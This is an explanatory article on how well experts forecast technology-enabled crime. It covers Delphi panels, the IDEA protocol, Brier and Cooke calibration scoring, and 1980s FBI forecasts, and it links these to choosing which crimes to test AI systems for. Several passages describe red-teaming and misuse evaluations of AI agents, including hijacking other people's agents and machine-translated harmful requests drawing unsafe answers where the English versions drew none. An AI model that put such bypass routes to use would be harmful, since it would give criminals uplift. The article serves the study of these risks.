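# How well experts foresee technology-enabled crime, and whom to ask about misuse of AI agents

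## What counts as a correct forecast of crime

Forecasts of technology-enabled crime predict which offences people will commit with a new technology. Researchers and governments have collected them since at least the 1980s, from police officers, engineers, academics and sometimes hackers, mostly to plan policing and prevention. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and the government bodies that examine their products, now have a narrower use for them because they must decide which crimes to test an AI system for.

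A test of this kind can cover only crimes that somebody has thought of. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 evaluations on fourteen language models for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. All the evaluations concerned three crimes: romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive, and identity theft. The team followed each crime through six stages, from planning to scaling up, and wrote separate versions for an unskilled person acting alone, a technically skilled one and an organised group. Of the models' answers, 88.5% scored one or two on a six-point scale of how directly a criminal could use them, meaning they were refusals or generic information. That figure applies only to text answers about these three frauds, and the evaluations provide no evidence about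 other crimes. The institute's summary for general readers, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, warns that AI-generated images, audio and video may help a fraudster to a different degree, which the team did not measure.

The team chose these three because they are common and costly, and because law enforcement and policy experts recommended them. These criteria are reasonable when romance fraud alone costs people in Britain £106 million a year, but they can never select a crime nobody has committed yet, because it has no prevalence to measure.

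Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a test built on a fixed list of harms will miss any harm not on the list, however thoroughly the listed ones are searched. Gaikwad therefore separates searching a known list, which software does faster and more cheaply than people, from adding to it, which usually takes someone who knows the setting where the missing harm occurs. Similarly, around 1990 academic cryptographers were checking the mathematics of cash-machine systems, while almost all the actual fraud came through faulty implementation, mistakes in deployment and exploited human procedures.

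Gaikwad's experiment only partly supports the argument. Gaikwad gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English, then machine translations of them in five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers to the English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones. Because every request came from the same list, the result shows that a test can miss unsafe answers in other languages, but not whether the list omitted any crimes.

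### The basic terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or payment accounts. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, an agent can do harm directly, for instance by hacking a website on its own, whereas a chatbot often does harm through a person who acts on its answer.

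*Misuse* means deliberately using an AI system to commit a crime or to help with one. It doesn't include damage that an agent causes without anyone asking for it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) divides the misuse of agents into two kinds. Offenders may run their own agents, at present mainly for cyberattacks, or hijack agents that other people operate, particularly to get sensitive information. Forecasters who consider only the first kind will miss crimes committed with the victim's own agent.

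A *misuse evaluation* tests whether, and how much, an AI system would help someone commit a given harmful act. The amount of help is called *uplift*, meaning the increase in an offender's success, speed or scale that comes from using the system. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to run such an evaluation: automated tests, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials, in which researchers compare how people do at a task with and without the AI system. Each method involves an assumption about the offender. A fixed set of prompts, for example, represents an offender who never changes approach after a refusal.

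People who want expert judgment about future crime have mostly gathered it in one of three ways.

- **Delphi panel.** Experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds they see a summary of what the others answered, and they may revise their own answers.
- **Scenario workshop.** Participants meet to build or rate descriptions of possible futures. They usually attach no probabilities to them.
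- **Red-teaming.** Practitioners play the attacker against a system to find out what someone could do with it or to it. At the UK AI Security Institute, as its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes, subject experts act out how criminals would use an AI model, and what they find feeds into the automated tests.

Red-teaming can thus both suggest ideas about crime and test for it. These two uses are easy to confuse when a red team reports finding nothing. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's make-up and instructions can change which risks it covers, and that a team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

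### Why crime is hard to forecast

Offenders adapt to the measures taken against them. Ekblom, in *Future Imperfect*, a 2001–02 article from the research side of the British Home Office, called this a never-ending arms race. Car thieves learned to muffle alarms with quick-setting foam, and a new universal spanner, sold by mail order, could undo the oddly shaped bolts that secured fittings in public buildings. Projecting past trends can produce forecasts like "expect more property crime", but Ekblom argued that it cannot predict specific methods like the foam or the spanner. To predict those, somebody has to "think thief", or look at a new product as a thief would.

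A new technology is also seldom enough by itself to cause a crime. Some of Ekblom's cases involve hardly any technology. In one, burglars climb on wheeled rubbish bins that a borough has handed out, and in another, fraudsters find loopholes in a new government benefit system. Ekblom lists eleven immediate conditions that must come together before a crime occurs, covering the offender's motives and resources, the target, the setting and the people who might step in. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same argument about AI in draft guidelines of January 2025, which say that the risk of misuse depends partly on the model and partly on what malicious actors want and can afford, and on society's defences. An engineer can therefore be right about what an agent can do and still be wrong about the crime. For example, an agent that can fill in account applications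 is of little use to a fraudster until some bank accepts applications from software, so a change in the bank's rules may matter more than a better agent.

A forecast can prevent the crime it predicts. If an expert warns of a crime and a bank or a developer closes the gap, the crime never happens and the forecast looks wrong, even though the warning did what the expert hoped. Ekblom ranks this outcome, "seeing the wave coming and taking avoiding action", above any quick reaction afterwards. But every failed forecaster can claim that a warning prevented the crime. The claim deserves belief only with evidence that somebody acted on the warning in time, that the measure could plausibly have stopped the crime and, ideally, that the crime did occur in places that took no such measure. This problem especially affects forecasts used in misuse evaluations, because those evaluations are meant to help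 developers block what the experts feared.

Forecasts of crime are hard to check afterwards because the records are poor. Criminals hide what they do, and Mai and colleagues observe that incident reports rarely record which AI model an offender used. According to Bengio and colleagues, victims of AI-driven fraud, including institutions, often keep quiet out of embarrassment. Maras writes in *AI crime* that "we don't really know" how widespread AI crime is, because countries share no standard categories for it or standard way of collecting data. The available evidence is mostly press coverage, court cases and incident databases, and Gaikwad cites research showing that those databases draw largely on English-language news.

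One good court case can prove that a forecast crime occurred, but a lack of recorded cases is much weaker evidence that it did not, particularly when the victims never learn what happened to them or live where no English-language reporter works.

### Scoring a forecast

Scoring starts by sorting crimes into three groups. A *hit* is a forecast crime that occurred, a *miss* is a crime that occurred but that nobody on the panel forecast, and a *false alarm* is a forecast crime that did not occur in the period. Ekblom remarks that being caught unawares and raising false alarms can both be harmful. In a misuse evaluation, a false alarm wastes testers' time and may lead a developer to refuse harmless requests. A miss leaves a crime untested, and nobody notices the omission until the crime has victims.

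Counting hits alone is badly misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a panel publishes a list of 20 threats and 16 of them have occurred ten years later. The list looks 80% correct, but if 13 of those 16 were already common when the panel met, at most three of the hits could show foresight.

| Invented example | Threats on the list | Occurred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | 20 | 16 | 80% |
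| Already common when the panel met | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| New at the time | 7 | 3 | 43% |

Only the forecasts in the bottom row required foresight, and the panel got three of those seven right. A panel that listed only the 13 familiar crimes would have scored 100% without foreseeing anything.

Even the 43% does not account for crimes missing from the list. Measuring those requires starting with the crimes that did emerge over the ten years and counting how many the panel had named. If twelve new kinds of crime emerged (again an invented number), the panel named three of them, or a quarter. This second figure matters most to people who design tests, but it is harder to obtain because someone has to list the new crimes without looking at the forecast. The list also depends on how finely that person divides crime into kinds. For example, voice-cloning fraud against grandparents and against company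 accountants could count as one new crime or two.

When a forecast comes true, the first thing to check is whether the crime already existed when the experts made it. Experts can deserve partial credit. If police had a handful of cases on file and the experts said there would be thousands, they deserve credit for predicting the crime's growth, but not the crime itself. Similarly, they deserve credit only for predicting criminal use if researchers had already demonstrated the attack in a laboratory but no criminal had yet used it.

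A forecast should also be specific. "Criminals will use AI for fraud" is almost certain to come true, and it gives a tester nothing specific to test. "Fraudsters will use agents to open bank accounts in the names of dead people" could be wrong, for example because the offenders steal the identities of living people or hire people to open the accounts by hand. Specific forecasts are often right about the offence but wrong about the method. It is better to record the two results separately than to count the whole forecast as correct, since a test built on the wrong method would almost certainly have missed the real crime.

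A forecast needs a deadline, because without one it can never be counted as a false alarm. Its defenders can always say "not yet". If a panel expects a crime within five years and it arrives after fifteen, the panel did foresee the crime, but anyone who spent money according to its schedule spent it too early. Relative importance also matters. If an expert ranks one crime first and another last, and the first happens twice and the second a million times, counting hits would still give the expert a perfect score.

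Some forecasts cannot be scored as right or wrong. Where the records are too thin to show whether a crime occurred, the fair verdict is "unknown". Counting unknowns as right or wrong without saying so can make almost any panel look good or bad. Forecasts that may have led people to prevent the predicted crime should also be listed separately, with the evidence for that explanation.

### Three different tasks

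People often speak of an expert being good at forecasting crime as if that were one ability. It covers at least three.

*Thinking of a crime* means adding a new crime to the list. It takes close knowledge of some setting, such as how a benefits office checks claims or what a night-shift bank clerk may approve alone, and Ekblom's willingness to think like a thief. The measure of success is how few important crimes the list leaves out. Someone who proposes thirty crimes, including two that turn out to matter and that nobody else had named, has done this task well, even though the same list would score badly as a set of predictions.

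*Ranking crimes* means ordering them by likely harm or by how soon each will arrive. Few people know several kinds of crime well enough to compare them. A specialist may know payment fraud thoroughly and have no idea whether it will grow faster than blackmail. Rankings also depend on an unstated choice about what counts as worse. Two experts who agree on every fact can still order a list differently if one counts the money lost and the other counts the victims.

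*Giving a probability* means saying how likely a stated crime is by a stated date. Statistical habits help here, such as asking how often similar things have happened before and not assuming that a crime is likely because it is easy to imagine. An insurance actuary might do this very well for known frauds without ever thinking of a new one. A single answer is almost impossible to score. If an expert gives a crime a 10% chance and it happens, the expert may have been wrong, or may have been right about a one-in-ten event. Telling the two apart takes a series of forecasts, which a scorer can check against how often the events occurred. The questions also have to be precise enough for everyone to agree afterwards on what happened.

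## How expert judgments are collected, combined and tested

Formal procedures for questioning experts date from the 1950s, when the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, wanted estimates of things nobody could measure. The heise online article *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes an early exercise in which the mathematician Olaf Helmer, working with Norman Dalkey, asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed the range to between 167 and 360. Because no such attack has happened, it is unknown whether the estimates also became more accurate.

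### The Delphi method

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the Delphi method, and *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) sets out its full five-step form.

1. The panellists write down which issues matter, and the organiser turns their lists into one questionnaire.
2. Each panellist answers it alone. For a future event, the question is often by what date the event has a 50% chance of having happened.
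3. The organiser sends everybody the median answer and the quartiles, which are the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers. Panellists outside that middle half may have to give their reasons, anonymously.
4. Everybody answers again, and the organiser repeats the cycle until the answers stop moving.
5. The mean or median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast.

Anonymity is meant to let panellists judge an argument without knowing the rank of the person who made it, and change their minds without losing face. Most organisers skip step 1, the open round, and begin with their own questions. That saves work, but in a panel on crime, panellists can most easily add an offence the organisers hadn't thought of during the open round.

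Panellists' answers nearly always converge over the rounds. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported "pronounced convergence" in most of RAND's exercises. But convergence is weak evidence of knowledge, because a panellist with no idea of the answer has good reason to move towards the median. In 1996 Rowe and Wright tested the effect of feedback by giving some people only the group's averages between rounds, others only the group's reasons, and others nothing. People who saw reasons changed their answers less than the rest, but the changes they made tended to be towards the truth. Rowe and Wright therefore advise organisers to circulate everyone's reasons, including those of panellists near the middle, since two people can reach the same number for different reasons. They also suggest panels of five to 20 people from different specialities, and about three rounds.

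### The IDEA protocol

*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a method in which experts talk to each other, which Delphi panellists never do. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts research a question and answer it privately. They then see how their answers compare and discuss them with a facilitator, in a workshop, by telephone or by email. The facilitator doesn't push for agreement. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and show whether everyone has read the question the same way. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers combine the second answers mathematically. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, have since used the protocol for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

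For quantities, IDEA uses a question in four steps. Suppose the organisers want to know how many cases of a certain fraud the banks of one country will report next year. They ask each expert:

- What is the lowest plausible number?
- What is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best guess?
- How sure are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and your highest?

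Experts give the extremes before their best guess because people who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it and give too narrow a range. Starting with the extremes makes them think about how each could come about. Their confidence that the range contains the truth must be at least 50%, because a lower figure would imply that they think the truth probably lies outside it, which experts rarely believe. For questions about whether a single event will happen, experts give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth step, the confidence rating, because it would ask for a probability about a probability.

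Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol with questions about the Great Barrier Reef. They invited 305 people and randomly assigned the 76 who took part to eight groups. The participants, who varied in expertise, estimated 14 quantities that monitoring programmes were about to measure, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef and the number of stranded turtles. Pooled answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and the discussion round improved both. One person sometimes outperforms a group, but Hemming and colleagues cite earlier studies in which organisers could rarely identify that person beforehand. In many fields, neither years of experience nor a colleague's recommendation predicted who would judge uncertain quantities well.

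### The Brier score

The usual grade for forecasts of yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

In the formula for the Brier score, *n* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the expert gave, and *o* is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An expert who gives a crime a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, while someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Experts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Some procedures only order threats and produce no probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier score. One example is q-sorting, in which participants arrange scenarios on a fixed grid.

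Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, objects that the Brier score mixes two abilities. In Cooke's example, two experts forecast rain on 1,000 days, each using ten different probabilities, from 5% to 95%, a hundred times apiece. The first expert is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 35 of the 100 days given a 35% chance, and likewise for the other probabilities. With the second expert, it never rains on days given less than a 50% chance and always rains on days given more. The second expert's probabilities are badly calibrated, yet they get the better Brier score, 0.0825 against 0.1675 (lower is better).

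Cooke takes this as a reason not to add up scores of this kind. It could also be a reason to prefer the second expert, who correctly identifies the wet days but is underconfident. Someone choosing which crimes to test an AI system for may gain more from knowing which crimes will occur than from having accurate probabilities, whereas an insurer setting a price needs the probabilities to be accurate.

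Rare events cause a different problem because the score barely distinguishes an expert who gets their frequency right from one who calls them impossible. If two of 100 possible crimes occurred, for example, an expert who had given every crime a 2% chance would score 0.0196, and one who had given every crime a 0% chance would score 0.02.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights each expert's judgments by how well the expert does on a test. The test consists of *seed questions*, whose true answers the organisers know or soon will. Experts answer them just before the questions of interest or mixed in with them. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, prefer seed questions that ask for real predictions in the experts' own field, such as figures due in an official report next month. Their last resort is past facts from a neighbouring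 field. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for an elicitation of ordinary size, compared with eight to ten in older guidance.

For every question an expert gives three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The 5% quantile is the value that the expert thinks the truth has only a 5% chance of falling below. The three numbers cut the possible answers into four bins, and an expert who judges uncertainty well should find the true values falling into them in the shares

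$$p=(0.05,\;0.45,\;0.45,\;0.05)$$

Write *s* for the shares the organisers actually observe over *N* seed questions. The distance between the two is the relative information

$$I(s\,|\,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's quantiles are right and the questions are independent, 2*N* times this distance follows roughly a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert would, by bad luck alone, do at least this badly:

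$$\text{Cal}=1-F_3\big(2N\,I(s\,|\,p)\big)$$

where *F*₃ is the chi-square distribution function. The table applies the formula to three invented experts with 20 seed questions each.

| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | 2*N* × *I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 25.2 | 0.000014 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 |

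Expert A's true values fall in exactly the expected proportions. For expert B the observed shares are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, so the distance is 0.3 ln 6 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.25 ln 5, or about 0.631, and multiplying by 40 gives 25.2. Eleven of the 20 true values fell outside expert B's ranges, when only two should have. A well-calibrated expert would do that badly about once in 70,000 tries. Six true values fell outside expert C's ranges, also compared with an expected two, but expert C still passes the usual 5% threshold.

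Calibration alone would reward an expert for giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst fixes a background range that covers all the experts' answers and spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. The information score is the average, over the questions, of the relative information between the expert's distribution and a flat one:

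$$\text{Inf}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_{ij}}$$

where *r* is the share of the background range that bin *i* takes up on question *j*. (That is the formula for a flat background. Analysts use a logarithmic one for quantities that span several orders of magnitude.) On a scale from 0 to 100, quantiles of 10, 50 and 90 score about 0.04, and quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15.

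The weight is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off α:

$$w=\text{Cal}\times\text{Inf}\;\;\text{if Cal}\ge\alpha,\qquad w=0\;\;\text{otherwise}$$

If expert A gave the wide ranges on every question and expert B gave the narrow ones, B would be about 31 times as informative, but A's weight would be 0.037 and B's 0.000016. Without a cut-off, B would have about 0.04% of their combined weight. Any cut-off above 0.000014 would give B no weight. Expert B may still know the subject better than A, but can't say how uncertain that knowledge is.

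The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest product of calibration and information, which can exclude most of the experts. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists the scores of eleven fish experts who answered questions about Lake Erie. Their calibration scores ran from 0.000002 to 0.76, and nine passed 0.05. The expert who scored 0.76 received all the weight, although two others had slightly higher products of calibration and information.

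Hanea and Nane warn against reading such differences closely. With ten seed questions, no expert can score above 0.83, because ten true values can't be split among the bins in the ideal proportions. In their example, two experts give the same ranges on all ten questions and differ only in four medians, which one expert happens to get exactly right. A true value equal to the median is counted in the bin below it, so the expert with the four exact medians scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83.

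Bad judges can also pass short tests. Cooke calculated that a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, has a 54% chance of falling below the 0.05 threshold with ten seed questions and only a 36% chance with five.

How organisers combine the answers matters even when they weight all experts equally. Many average the endpoints of the experts' ranges. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, this gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both consider unlikely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) recommends averaging the whole distributions, which keeps both possibilities open. In one of its cases, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians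 was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

### Delphi against meetings and averages

Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (1969) reports his early experiments at RAND, in which 14 groups of students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac questions (factual questions whose answers can be looked up). More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates worse and anonymous feedback improved them.

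Rowe and Wright later collected the studies that compared Delphi with simpler ways of getting judgments from the same kind of people. In twelve studies, Delphi was more accurate than the average judgment of people who never interacted; in two it was less accurate, and two were ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties.

Of the twelve comparisons that favoured Delphi, only five found a statistically significant improvement, and two of those five may be analyses of the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not, or by a margin that chance could explain. In the remaining two, it was better only under some conditions. Jolson and Rossow found that computing staff and naval personnel grew more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields, and less accurate on other questions. Parenté and colleagues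 found that Delphi improved predictions of when an event would occur but not of whether it would. For a crime that nobody has committed yet, organisers usually want to know whether it will happen. When Brockhoff compared Delphi groups with meetings, the Delphi groups did better on almanac questions and worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may simply have been harder.

Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), also found that Delphi has no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These experiments therefore give an organiser who prefers IDEA's discussion round no reason to choose Delphi instead.

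The sharpest criticism of Delphi came from Harold Sackman at RAND, in *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) and then in a book, *Delphi Critique* (Sackman, 1975). After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he judged the method by the standards that psychologists apply to questionnaires. He found that organisers chose their "experts" by no repeatable method, asked vague questions and accepted snap judgments on complicated issues. He also found that, in most cases, the answers of experts and laypeople were indistinguishable. He regarded the consensus as "manipulated group suggestion" and illustrated this with the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People who watch the light together come to agree on how far it has moved. The most serious problem for a forecasting method was that hardly anyone compared the forecasts with what happened.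 Sackman wanted companies and governments to stop using Delphi until somebody had validated it.

Kreling (1977) made such a comparison soon afterwards in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asking contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many contributors had become "thoroughly disillusioned" with the project.

Experiments weaken part of Sackman's case against Delphi. Jolson and Rossow's 1971 panels suggest that knowledge of the field does matter, and Rowe and Wright's much later test of feedback shows that people don't merely conform when they are given reasons to consider. Sackman did not systematically compare Delphi with rival forecasting techniques, so his book gives no evidence that the rigorous questionnaires he preferred would predict better. He also conceded that he had "suggested, but not proven" that most Delphi results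 were unreliable.

His complaint about the lack of validation has held up better. A quarter of a century later, the journal editors' *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* still noted that there were few validation studies and that these often didn't report the conditions under which the panel had worked. Many of the existing experiments asked students trivia questions and gave them simplified feedback. These experiments may understate how well Delphi works, as Rowe and Wright believe, because participants who don't know the subject have nothing useful to tell each other between rounds.

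### Do weights pick out better experts?

Cooke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts in 49 studies since 2006 failed Cooke's test, with calibration scores below 0.05 on questions from their own fields. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in older studies also scored below 0.05. Governments and companies had chosen these people as specialists.

Differences in the experts' scores might still be due to luck, such as an expert being tired or distracted on the day. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel, creating imaginary experts with a mix of real experts' answers, and repeated this a thousand times per study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in about two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Lasting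 differences between experts therefore exist in most panels, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

Showing that the weights improve forecasts is harder, because the organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about. Researchers therefore compute the weights from some of the seed questions and test them on the others. The results were mixed at first. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that weighted panels beat unweighted ones in nine of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40.

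Cooke argues that testing forecasts by leaving out one question at a time is unfair to methods that weight experts by their record. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. If the coin has landed equally often on each side, the two experts deserve equal weight. But when the tester leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast for heads rises from 50% to 68%. The tester then scores that forecast against the omitted tail.

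Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead computed weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the remaining 20%. Weighted panels had the higher combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and weighted panels scored higher in 42, which chance would produce about once in five million tries. The weighted panels were slightly less well calibrated than the unweighted ones, with average calibration scores of 0.43 against 0.54, but had higher combined scores because their ranges were much narrower. Cooke devised the model and co-wrote both papers, so the independent doubts of Clemen and of Lin and Cheng still deserve some consideration. However, the coin argument is sound and the later samples are larger.

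The method's gain is an average, and any one set of weights can be fragile. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues computed weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

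Forecasting tournaments also suggest that past results can identify good forecasters. In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which teams put probabilities on current events. According to Colson and Cooke, the winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which recruited more than 3,000 ordinary citizens and picked a small group of "superforecasters" purely on their results. The IDEA team also competed, and Hemming and colleagues report that performance on earlier, similar questions identified its most valuable forecasters. Choosing forecasters this way did not require credentials, but it did require a steady supply of questions that resolved soon enough for the forecasts to be scored.

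### Crimes nobody has yet committed

The applications that Cooke and colleagues highlight include nuclear safety, air pollution, food-borne disease, ice sheets and volcanoes. Criminals, unlike volcanoes, can change their plans in response to a forecast. Hanea and Nane also see no reason to expect that skill at one type of task carries over to another, so good calibration among volcanologists doesn't show that fraud investigators are well calibrated. A panel of security experts therefore needs its own seed questions. These could ask how many cases of a known fraud the next police statistics will show, or what share of employees will click on the link in a company's upcoming phishing exercise.

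In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) built a test of this sort for cybersecurity, though with language models as the panellists. Five simulated experts estimated how often an AI agent had succeeded at hacking tasks, after seeing the results of other agents. For the two strongest models, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. The ranges that the simulated experts gave contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These were estimates of published test results, whereas Lorenz and Fritz note that people usually want to know the chance that a given attacker succeeds against a given target. That chance is a rate under assumptions, and the outcome of a single real attack is consistent with a wide range of rates. They therefore propose indirect checks, such as whether estimates are accurate on similar questions with known answers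 and whether they move the right way when new evidence arrives. These checks can expose worthless estimates, but an estimate that passes may still be wrong about the real attack.

Cooke's method also fits new crimes poorly because it works on quantities, such as how many or how much, and not on yes-or-no questions such as whether anyone will commit a certain crime at all. Hanea and Nane note that the version for yes-or-no events needs many more seed questions and has seen little use. The Brier score can handle such events, but only after a long wait and with many forecasts. Suppose a panel names 20 new and unrelated crimes, gives each a 5% chance of occurring within ten years, and one of them occurs. If the panel was right, this was the most likely result, with a probability of 38%. If the true chance was 10% per crime, the probability of this result was still 27%. Ten years of waiting would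 therefore hardly show whether the panel had been right or had understated the danger by half.

Finally, all of these studies grade answers to questions that someone else wrote. Rowe and Wright observe that experiments on Delphi always leave out the open first round, in which panellists propose the questions. The experiments therefore show a good deal about how to improve a panel's estimates, but almost nothing about whether the panel would have thought of the right crime.

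## American Delphi panels of police experts and hackers, 1986 and 1995

In the mid-1980s William Tafoya, an FBI agent working on a doctorate, asked a Delphi panel about the future of American policing. According to the abstract of his dissertation, *Delphi Forecast of the Future of Law Enforcement* (Tafoya, 1986), a national telephone survey in 1984 identified 300 experts. Tafoya picked eight scholars and seven law enforcement experts from this list to represent the country's specialists in police management. They answered four anonymous questionnaires by post. They listed the topics they considered vital in the open first round, then answered 25 forced-choice questions on traditional crime, high technology, police professionalism and other subjects in the other three. They reached a consensus on 17 of the questions.

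Nothing in the abstract suggests that the panel included computer specialists, so its knowledge of computers was probably second-hand. The panellists knew police departments, and the two quoted in *The Future of Policing* (Tafoya, 1990) discuss those. A police executive describes a general feeling that "there is no need to change", and a scholar says police executives "are not risk takers".

### Tafoya's dated forecasts

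The abstract gives dates for two forecasts, one about computer crime and one about riots. Tafoya gave more in a 1989 speech to California police chiefs, which the Los Angeles Times covered in *Police Chiefs Warned of Crimes of the Future*. He told the chiefs that his forecasts were the consensus of 15 leading experts, though it is unclear from the article whether the panel had agreed on all of them.

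**Computer crime as a threat to the economy and security by 1990.** Computer crime was not new in 1986, so the panel can get credit only for predicting its growth. *The Impact of Abuses to Computer Information Systems* (Lentini, 1990) cites the research firm SRI's count of 669 incidents between 1958 and 1979. The panel's prediction about security came true more than a year before 1990. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that jammed about 6,000 computers on a Pentagon communications network. Within a month an unidentified hacker had broken into Milnet, which linked hundreds of defence firms and government research centres.

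The economic half of the forecast is impossible to score. Estimates of the damage from Morris's program ranged from a few thousand dollars to $90 million. *How Will Medium Size Law Enforcement Agencies Investigate High Technology Crime* (Muramoto, 1995) reports annual estimates for all American computer crime from $143 million to $41 billion, which Donn Parker of SRI considered statistically invalid. Even the highest figure was less than 1% of American output, and the panel set no level at which a loss becomes a threat.

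Tafoya was less accurate about who the offenders would be. He told the police chiefs that they would "very soon" be chasing crooks in $500 suits, with a gold Rolex and a laptop in a Gucci case. That description fits an embezzler well enough, but not Morris or the 414 Group, the Milwaukee hackers who had already broken into the computers of businesses, hospitals and government agencies.

**Massive civil disorder by 1999.** In the speech, this forecast became one of rioting in 1999 that would "eclipse" the violence of the 1960s. The 1992 Los Angeles riots killed more than 50 people, more than the riots in Watts in 1965 or Detroit in 1967. But disorder in other cities was brief, whereas riots broke out in more than 100 cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in 1968. The panel expected unrest throughout the country, so this forecast was a false alarm.

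No national wave of riots had occurred by the panel's date, partly because the trends behind the forecast changed. In *Rioting in the Streets*, Tafoya (1990) defended the prediction by citing the national debt, unemployment among black and Hispanic Americans, racist violence and the decline of the nuclear family. Unemployment then fell for most of the 1990s.

There is no good evidence that Tafoya's warning prevented riots, though it may have helped. His 1989 speech advised that steps taken at once might "derail" the trend and that heavy-handed policing could set off riots, and many departments adopted community policing in the following decade. The Los Angeles riots also fit his account of the cause, as they began when a jury acquitted police officers whom a bystander had filmed beating a black motorist, Rodney King. But departments had other reasons to adopt community policing, and the economic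 boom explains the calm at least as well.

The forecast of **a 50% rise in white-supremacist terrorism between 1984 and 1995** was wrong as a count, because the FBI recorded far fewer terrorist incidents of all kinds in 1995 than in 1984. But one of the 1995 incidents was the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The bomber, Timothy McVeigh, was an anti-government extremist who admired a white-supremacist novel. Tafoya was right that the gravest threat that year came from inside the country, but a forecast of the number of attacks could not reflect how deadly a single attack would be.

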